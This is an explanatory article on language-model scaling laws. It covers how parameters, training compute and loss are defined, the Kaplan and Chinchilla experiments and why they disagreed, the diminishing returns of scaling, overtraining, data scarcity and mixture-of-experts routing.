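# Scaling laws, parameter counts and training compute as evidence about AI progress

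## What parameter counts, training compute and loss measure

A large language model is a neural network that learns from examples to predict text. Researchers describe one by its parameter count (how big it is), its training compute (how much arithmetic went into training it) and its loss (how far off its predictions are, on average). Scaling laws are fitted equations that relate the loss to the other two. Forecasters, journalists and AI companies now cite these as evidence that AI progress will continue, speed up or stall. Each quantity has a fairly exact definition, but none directly measures what a model can do.

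### Parameters and tokens

A parameter is a number in a neural network that is set automatically during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as layers of connected nodes. Most parameters are weights, which are the strengths of the connections between nodes. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely.

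A token is the unit of text that the model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study from the AI company OpenAI, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word, a ratio that varies with the tokenizer.

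Even a parameter count depends on a convention about what to include. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. One of their smallest models had 2 layers and a width of 128, which gives about 0.4 million parameters by their formula. The embeddings add more than 6 million, so two people could correctly report the model's size as 0.4 million or nearly 7 million. The choice matters much less in large models, where embeddings are a small share of the total. Today, the gap between total and active parameters matters more. It arises in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network.

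### Pretraining, post-training and inference

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text while the training algorithm adjusts its parameters. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then make it usable through post-training. They fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer.

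Inference compute is the arithmetic needed to run a trained model. It rises with the amount of text the model reads and writes, including any reasoning it writes out before answering. Bengio and colleagues compare answering at once with reasoning first, using a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once gave "sugar cube". A reasoning model wrote out several candidates, rejected a pencil and a candle, and settled on coffee beans.

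According to the same review, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. This makes it harder to track progress with a single measure, because post-training normally leaves the parameter count unchanged and pretraining loss is measured before post-training begins.

### Training compute

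Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed in training a model. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is different from FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, which measures the speed of chips and data centers. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s (one petaflop/s) for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which some papers call a petaflop/s-day.

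The terms used for an amount of computation can be ambiguous. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) uses "total FLOPS" for an amount, though elsewhere "FLOPS" often means a speed. Bengio and colleagues point out that people also use "compute" for the number of calculations a processor can perform per second, or just for the chips.

Published figures for training compute usually come from a formula. Its derivation starts with the forward pass, in which a model processes a token to produce a prediction. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition of the product to a running sum, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

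Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. At every layer it involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the algorithm needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4. Adding the forward pass gives 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and over a whole training run:

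training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, based on a less rounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A cluster that sustained 100 petaflop/s would need a little over 36 days to do that much computation.

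The formula ignores most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which the model relates a token to the ones before it. Brown and colleagues justify this by noting that attention typically took less than 10% of the total compute in the models they analysed. The omission causes a larger error as texts get longer. By the formulas that Kaplan and colleagues give, the ignored part equals the rest of the forward pass once the text is 12 times as long, in tokens, as the model is wide, which is 120,000 tokens for a width of 10,000. The true amount of compute also varies with how engineers implement the model, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) acknowledges. That study still uses the formula rather than measured chip time, so that its runs stay comparable.

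The formula should include only the parameters the model uses for each token. Brown and colleagues count only 3 FLOP per parameter per token for Google's T5 models, because each token passes through half of the network. For the same reason, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

Parameter count and training compute can be almost unrelated. The table below combines figures from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) with figures for one model from *ÜberWeb*.

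| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |

A parameter count without a token count is a poor guide to how much training a model has had. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but took slightly less compute to train, and Qwen3-1.7B took more compute than GPT-3 with about a hundredth of the parameters.

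Compute for the other stages can be counted the same way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token for fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning it counts 8, because the model has to write its answers (2) before it learns from them (6), or 10 if a reference copy of the model also scores each answer. Inference needs only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For GPT-3 that is 350 billion FLOP for every token it reads or writes, so its inference compute would overtake its training compute after 900 billion tokens, a total that a popular product could plausibly reach.

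An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, repeats *New York Times* figures of 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) calculations to train GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10^27) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, a rise of between seven and eight orders of magnitude. Charts of such growth generally have a logarithmic axis, on which the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. When compute is on a logarithmic horizontal axis, a steadily climbing line can make progress look effortless, even though each step to the right takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

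### Loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that, in an invented case, the model gives these probabilities:

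| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| I really | like | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 1/4 | 1.39 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 1.39, and lower is better. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 would have a 0 in that column, and one that it gave a probability of one in a thousand would have 6.9, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot.

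Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so it gives the same information on another scale. Here it is 4, which loosely means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Raschka cautions in a separate explainer that this is only an intuition, since real probabilities vary a great deal from one position to the next. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model that gave equal probability to every token in the vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8. Some writers call the loss log-perplexity, because it is the logarithm of perplexity, and others call it cross-entropy. A fall of 0.1 in the loss always lowers perplexity by about 10%.

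Loss is averaged per token, so comparing the losses of models with different tokenizers can mislead. Suppose a second model gives the words of the chocolate sentence the same total probability, but its tokenizer splits "chocolate" in two. The total in the last column is still 4.16, but dividing it by four tokens instead of three lowers the loss to 1.04 and the perplexity to 2.8, even though the second model predicts the sentence no better.

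On the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, and that this makes Anthropic's per-token figures look better. One remedy Raschka suggests is to divide by characters or bytes of text instead of tokens. Both models in the example then have a loss of about 0.27 bits per character. A bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2.

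Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. A low loss on news articles does not guarantee a low loss on source code. A low loss on text from the training set may only show that the model has memorised it, so researchers normally test on text held out of training. Even a well-measured loss only shows how well a model predicts tokens, and a model can give high probability to common phrasing and still get the answer wrong. Raschka lists factual accuracy, reasoning, instruction following and safety among the things that loss does not directly measure.

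### What people use these quantities for

In public debate people use these quantities to rank models, to extrapolate progress, to argue that scaling has stopped and to draw legal lines.

Ranking models by size was natural when most were dense. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* introduced GPT-3 by its 175 billion parameters, "10x more than any non-sparse language model at the time". That was correct about size, but the table of models above shows how little can be inferred from it about training. More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed ranking by loss instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues for perplexity as "a metric to compare between model developers" and gives OpenAI's own measurements as a start. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, found the metric highly useful but objected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As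 Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that it covers only pretraining, "so it is missing at least half the picture".

Extrapolation extends a past trend into the future. *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes progress as "dominated by scale" and reports that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. A reader who accepts this can project the growth of compute and expect abilities to improve with it. Pachocki extrapolates from loss. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2), but he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

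People who claim that scaling is running out often point to the limited supply of text. Parekh calls human data "a fixed pile, and we are close to the bottom of it". He relies on an Epoch AI estimate that humans have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text and that developers will have used all of it by sometime between 2026 and 2032. Parekh expects machine-made data to take over, so he does not conclude that AI will stall, but others could use the same figures to argue that it will. Raschka, replying to the view that pretraining has already levelled off, wrote that it "is not plateauing, but it's boring", and pointed to OpenAI's falling losses. The two arguments are compatible because the supply of text is an input to training, while loss is a result of it.

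Legislators want a number they can apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and training compute is available early. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set a threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP, about 32 times the training compute of GPT-3. Pachocki proposes that developers agree among themselves on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would apply to a developer who reached the same predictive skill with less compute. Developers would need a common test text and a correction for tokenizers before they could apply a limit on loss.

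All of these arguments draw conclusions that go beyond the measurements they start from. OpenAI measured how well its base models predict held-out text, and Pachocki infers from this that important new abilities will appear at a particular loss. He may well be right, but that depends on how loss relates to what models can do, which a loss curve doesn't show.

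## Scaling-law experiments on size, data and compute

Most of the scaling laws that people cite come from two studies. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the earlier one in 2020. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the other, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in 2022. It gave different advice about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Both teams trained many fairly small models, recorded the loss of each and fitted equations to the results.

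### The 2020 power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the shape of the models, but this had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

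Scale mattered far more. The loss followed a power law in parameters, in tokens and in compute, as long as neither of the other two was holding the model back. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by the same factor, whatever the starting point. These were the fitted equations, with compute in petaflop/s-days:

| Limiting quantity | Fitted loss | Effect of ten times as much |
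|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Training tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Compute (C) | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% lower loss |

The compute equation assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best size grew as compute to the power 0.73, leaving the number of tokens to grow as compute to the power 0.27. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

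Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of these equations, which made it hard to know when to trust them. The equations also set no minimum loss, so they imply that enough scale would bring the loss to zero. That is impossible, because nobody can predict every word a person will write.

The team calculated that its own equations would contradict each other above about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, where the compute equation predicts a lower loss than the token equation allows for the recommended amount of text. They put the uncertainty in this crossing point at a factor of ten either way, and conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance around there. That is 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the *New York Times* figure for GPT-6 Astra, and language models went on improving well beyond it. The contradiction arose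 because the recommended amount of text grew so slowly with compute. If text grows with the square root of compute instead, the losses predicted by the two equations fall at nearly the same rate (exponents of 0.048 and 0.050), and the crossing point moves to an amount of compute far out of reach.

### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways:

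- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time. For each amount of compute, they then picked out the run with the lowest loss. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A small model could afford many tokens and a large one only a few. Plotting loss against size gave a valley, with the best size at the bottom. The exponent was 0.49.
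- They fitted one equation to all the final losses, which gave an exponent of 0.46.

All three results mean that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should increase each about 3.2 times. The fitted equation was:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, an estimate of how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect predictor. The next term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the last is the loss due to the limited amount of training. These two terms make up the reducible loss and shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The 1.69 applies only to DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so Pachocki's expected log-perplexity of about 0.7, which comes from a different test, does not contradict it.

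The exponent of 0.46 follows from the equation. Training compute is about 6ND, so doubling the parameters at a fixed budget halves the tokens. The best split is the point where the benefit of making the model slightly larger equals the harm from training it on less text. Solving for that point gives a best model size that grows as compute to the power 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), which is 0.45 with these rounded exponents and 0.46 with the unrounded ones.

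DeepMind already had a large model to compare against, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. For the same compute, the three methods recommended a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team trained one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and called it Chinchilla. Putting both models into the equation shows why it favoured the smaller one:

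| Model | Irreducible loss | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher was already so large that its size cost it little. It had much more to gain from extra text.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost everything the team measured. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4% and did worse on only four. It also needed about a quarter as much compute to run.

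Other differences between the models also affected the comparison. Chinchilla had a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), which improved its results, and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. It was also trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. For that reason the team put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on tests of text prediction. They had only these two runs at large scale. In a more closely matched comparison at 10^21 FLOP, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the size they recommended, and a 4.7-billion-parameter model, close to the size given by Kaplan's equation. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

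### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the learning-rate schedule helped to produce Kaplan and colleagues' larger exponent. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, and this decay improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues planned their runs for about 131 billion tokens and took the loss for less text from partway through those runs, when the learning rate had barely come down. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made shorter training look worse than it was.

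Later work found that the decay mattered little. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings hold most of the parameters in small models but a very small share in large ones. By Pearce and Song's formula, when a model's non-embedding parameters grow a thousandfold, from 10,000 to 10 million, its total grows only about twentyfold, from 1 million to 20 million. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much faster with compute than it does.

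Pearce and Song checked this by using the Chinchilla equation to simulate models in Kaplan's size range, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The best model size then seemed to grow as compute to the power 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't. Changing how the learning rate decayed only moved the exponent between 0.46 and 0.49.

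Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, with over 900 training runs on models of up to 901 million parameters. They started from a close match to Kaplan's setup and corrected one thing at a time. They aimed to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting for batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between updates). The adjustment had lowered it to 0.73.

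| Step | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
| Close match to Kaplan's setup | 0.84–0.86 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer settings for each size, with no decay | 0.50–0.52 |

Kaplan and colleagues had left the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, out of their compute count. In the smallest models, this layer accounts for about 90% of the compute. Their warm-up also lasted 1.57 billion tokens, so small models had to train on more text than was efficient to complete it. The learning-rate schedule contributed mainly through this warm-up. Adding decay lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final step reached Hoffmann's result without decay. Decay still gave a lower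 loss, so developers had good reason to keep using it.

Most of the problems in the OpenAI study were not programming errors, although a claim circulated in 2026 that a "bug" in it had misled the industry. Kaplan and colleagues left out embeddings on purpose, because this gave more consistent trends across models of different depths. The long warm-up and fixed batch size were poor settings for small models.

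Porian and colleagues describe the advice on dividing compute between model size and training data as influential in choosing the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Most of the largest models of the time were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. According to the published Chinchilla equation, a well-balanced run could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about a quarter of the compute. With constants that another team fitted in 2024, the figure is about half. The mistake wasted a lot of compute, but it did not affect the basic finding that more compute lowers the loss.

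### How much the fitted numbers can change

The 2024 constants came from Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, who extracted data on the Chinchilla runs from the original paper and fitted the same equation again. They later reported that they could reproduce DeepMind's constants exactly by averaging the errors across runs instead of adding them up. So there was a real slip in the fitting, but it was in the Chinchilla study. Pearce and Song give both versions:

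| Fit | Irreducible loss | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Best size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 / N^0.34 | 410.7 / D^0.28 | C^0.46 |
| Besiroglu, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 / N^0.35 | 2,085 / D^0.37 | C^0.51 |

The new exponent of 0.51 is closer to the results of DeepMind's other two methods, so the refit strengthened the main advice. It also shows that the runs only loosely constrain the loss floor. The original and the refit predict similar losses for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 and 1.97, but the reducible part is 0.25 in the original and 0.16 in the refit. Any estimate from the equation of how much pretraining can still improve therefore depends heavily on the choice of constants.

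Small differences also grow when people extrapolate. The best amount of training data for a trillion-parameter model is 21 trillion tokens by DeepMind's first method and 94 trillion by its fitted equation, although both rest on largely the same runs. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at their highest compute budgets, so even following their advice might make very large models too big. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers, that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions.

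Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper did not match the counts they calculated from the models' listed dimensions. The counts differed by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. When they refitted the scaling equation, both sets of counts gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

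Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, but the new ratio was still the same at every compute budget. Adding a fixed number to every count was worse. It distorts the counts of small models much more than those of large ones, so the best ratio changed as compute grew. Leaving out embeddings has a similar effect, which is why Kaplan's exponent was wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla. Their tests support that for errors in counting parameters, but all of them reuse DeepMind's original runs, so they are not evidence that the ratio holds for other training text or model designs.

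Researchers have begun to explain where the exponents come from. According to an online explainer called *Scaling Laws*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart (2026) derived a formula that predicts the exponent for data from measurable statistics of the text, such as how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. Liu's explanation, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, is based on the network. A model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Liu argues that the part of the loss caused by this interference is inversely proportional to the model's width. If explanations like these hold up, scaling laws would have a firmer basis than curve fitting, but a developer who changed the text or the network could still get a different law.

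### Diminishing returns and the "scaling paradox"

The compute needed to halve the loss gives a better idea of how hard it is to improve a model than the usual logarithmic charts do. The loss falls in an almost straight line on those charts, which is easy to mistake for steady returns.

In Kaplan's compute equation, the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. In the Chinchilla equation, the loss can't fall below 1.69, so no amount of compute can halve a loss of 3. If the developer splits compute optimally between model size and training data, the reducible part of the loss, which is the part above 1.69, falls as compute to the power −(0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.154.

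| Equation | Quantity to halve | Exponent | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | Whole loss | 0.050 | About 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann, 2022 | Reducible loss | 0.154 | About 91 times |
| Besiroglu, 2024 | Reducible loss | 0.178 | About 49 times |

The equations in the table describe similar curves but cover different parts of them, so the table doesn't show that scaling became thousands of times more efficient between 2020 and 2022. Pearce and Song simulated data from the Chinchilla equation and fitted Kaplan's equation, which has no floor term, to it. Using Kaplan's range of model sizes and excluding embedding parameters, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. Kaplan's figure before the batch-size adjustment was 0.057.

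The returns diminish in either case. If a developer starts from Chinchilla and increases compute tenfold three times, the loss falls by about 0.07, then 0.05, then 0.04, according to the published equation. These steps add 9, 90 and 900 times the compute Chinchilla used.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws, which people in AI speak of as a triumph, are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, Kaplan's equations imply that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew that fast. Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that in most areas of life people would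 expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

Ord's arithmetic is correct, but how bad the result looks depends on the measure. In his example, a millionfold increase in compute halves the loss, from 6 to 3. Because loss is a logarithm, the same improvement cuts perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty, from about 403 to about 20, which is a factor of 20 rather than 2. Ord also thinks the Chinchilla results make matters worse, because the loss falls more slowly than a power law would predict. This is true of the total loss, but any curve that approaches a floor bends this way, and the bend does not show that compute has become less effective at reducing the part of the loss above the floor.

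None of this rescues the idea of steady returns. On either scale, each extra unit of compute buys less than the one before. What the paradox cannot settle is whether the returns are worth having, and Ord does not claim that it does. The essay gives several reasons why AI companies might rationally keep going:

- When the laws were discovered, developers were using so little compute that they could increase it thousands of times before running out of money.
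- A small improvement in loss might have a large economic value.
- Models might become good enough to speed up AI research itself.

Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that compute had been rising about fourfold a year. At that pace, compute grows 91-fold in a little over three years and a millionfold in ten. Progress can therefore be fast per year but poor per unit of compute, which is how Ord resolves the paradox. A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, interprets the essay as saying that progress will stall fairly quickly unless something new comes along. Ord's essay describes rising costs and limits that might eventually stop further scaling, but it does not predict when.

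The value of a lower loss depends on what the model can do with it, which is a separate question with its own experiments.

### Why developers train far past 20 tokens per parameter

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It does not account for the cost of running the model, so it is not a general rule for how much data a model needs, though many people remember it that way.

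Suppose a developer wants a model as good as Chinchilla but half the size, with 35 billion parameters. The Besiroglu constants imply that it would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, and that training would take about 30% more compute. The smaller model would use 70 billion fewer FLOP for every token it reads or writes, which would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. This is why developers deliberately "overtrain" small models, meaning they train them past the compute-optimal point, even though the models keep improving beyond it.

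Developers now commonly train models on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. A blog post, *LLM Scaling Laws and the 680 Billion Question*, reports that GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, that Meta's Llama 3 8B had 1,875, and that by 2026 leading models routinely had over 200. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter. That is about a thousand times the Chinchilla ratio, but it doesn't show that the model is inefficient, because its developer wasn't aiming for the best performance per unit of training compute. The model's small size also doesn't show that it was cheap to train.

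A modest departure from the best ratio of model size to data requires little extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. They also pointed out that a smaller model would make sense for a developer who cared about the cost of running it.

Even for training alone, the best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.53, slightly faster than on ordinary text. Porian and colleagues cite work from the Chinese company DeepSeek that found an exponent of 0.578 on one collection of web text. Their own result on the same text was close to Chinchilla's, and they suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. They also cite a study by Hu and colleagues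 that found a higher ratio of tokens to parameters than Chinchilla's. Mixture-of-experts models need their own scaling laws because their total and active parameter counts differ.

### What happens when text runs short

If parameters and tokens should grow together, large models need enormous amounts of text. By DeepMind's first method, a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. That is more than two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for all public text (300 trillion tokens). The published equation asks for 1,426 trillion, almost five times the whole supply. These figures are the basis of the argument that scaling will stop when the text runs out. (How the forecasts of that date have fared is a separate matter.)

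The equation implies there is still room for improvement before then. Chinchilla's loss from limited training was 0.16 with 1.4 trillion tokens, and it would be 0.04 with 300 trillion tokens of equally good text. After that, a developer who used each token once could improve the model only by making it larger, and that benefit would eventually fade.

But developers can use text more than once. DeepMind fitted its equation to runs of less than one epoch (a full pass through the dataset), so the equation does not cover repetition. According to lecture notes also titled *Scaling Laws*, Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating tokens still helps, but the benefit shrinks predictably. Beyond a certain point, using compute to train a larger model helps more than using it for another pass through the same text.

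In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (November 2026), Vegesna, Baron and colleagues at the research company Q Labs summarise experiments in which they held the dataset fixed and varied the size of the model and the number of epochs. In the Chinchilla approach, the best model size for a fixed dataset is one parameter for every 20 tokens, but Q Labs found that the best size kept growing as compute increased.

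The usual obstacle to training on repeated data is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Large models that see the same text many times are especially prone to it. Developers can counter overfitting with weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. Earlier scaling laws for repeated data used the same weight decay at every scale and predicted that the loss would eventually rise with more compute. The Q Labs team found that the best weight decay increases steeply with both model size and the number of epochs. When they adjusted weight decay accordingly and averaged the predictions of several models, the loss kept falling as compute increased.

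Their equation extends Chinchilla's. U is the number of different tokens in the dataset, R the number of epochs and M the number of models in the ensemble (the group whose predictions they average):

loss = E + A / N^α + B / (UR)^β + P (R − 1)^δ (N / U^γ)^κ − F / (N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

The first three terms have the same form as in the Chinchilla equation, where UR is the total number of tokens seen. The term with P is the penalty for overfitting, which is zero after a single epoch. The term with F is the gain from the ensemble, which is zero for a single model. Part of the ensemble needs no extra training compute, because the team saves copies of a model at different points in one run and averages them. Each model from a separate run needs the compute of a full training run.

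The title refers to an extrapolation. For a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's ratio gives a model of 250 billion parameters. At 10^29 FLOP, the Q Labs equation gives about 7,000 times as many, roughly 1.75 quadrillion, spread across an ensemble of models. This is far beyond the range of the experiments. The team reports that its recommended settings stayed close to the best at 16 times the compute used for fitting. But one of the datasets behind those settings had 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of 5 trillion, and 10^29 FLOP is about 100 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The experiments directly support the finding that larger models can make better use of scarce text, but the factor of 7,000 is about as well supported as any other extrapolation over that distance. DeepMind's own methods gave results that differed more than fourfold for a trillion-parameter model.

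When text is scarce, developers therefore have reason to use more parameters per token, but larger models are more expensive to run. At 2 FLOP per parameter, an ensemble with 1.75 quadrillion parameters would need 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP for every token it processed or generated, 10,000 times as much as GPT-3. That would be too expensive for most products, although a developer might still train such an ensemble and then train a smaller model on its output.

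## Experiments on mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its "size" can mean either its total parameter count or the number used per token, and commentators often confuse the two.

### How a router splits the parameter count

In each layer of a transformer, attention comes first, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of a model's parameters. An MoE layer has several of them, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses among them. For each token, the layer works as follows:

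1. The router multiplies the list of numbers that represents the token by its own parameters, which gives a score for every expert.
2. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores. In many models it keeps two.
3. It converts their scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

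The other experts do not process that token. The next token may go to different experts, and the router in the next layer chooses again. The router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven use.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model rarely specialize in subjects such as law or chemistry, despite their name. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the paper that introduced Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, reports that the choice of expert seemed to depend more on syntax than on subject.

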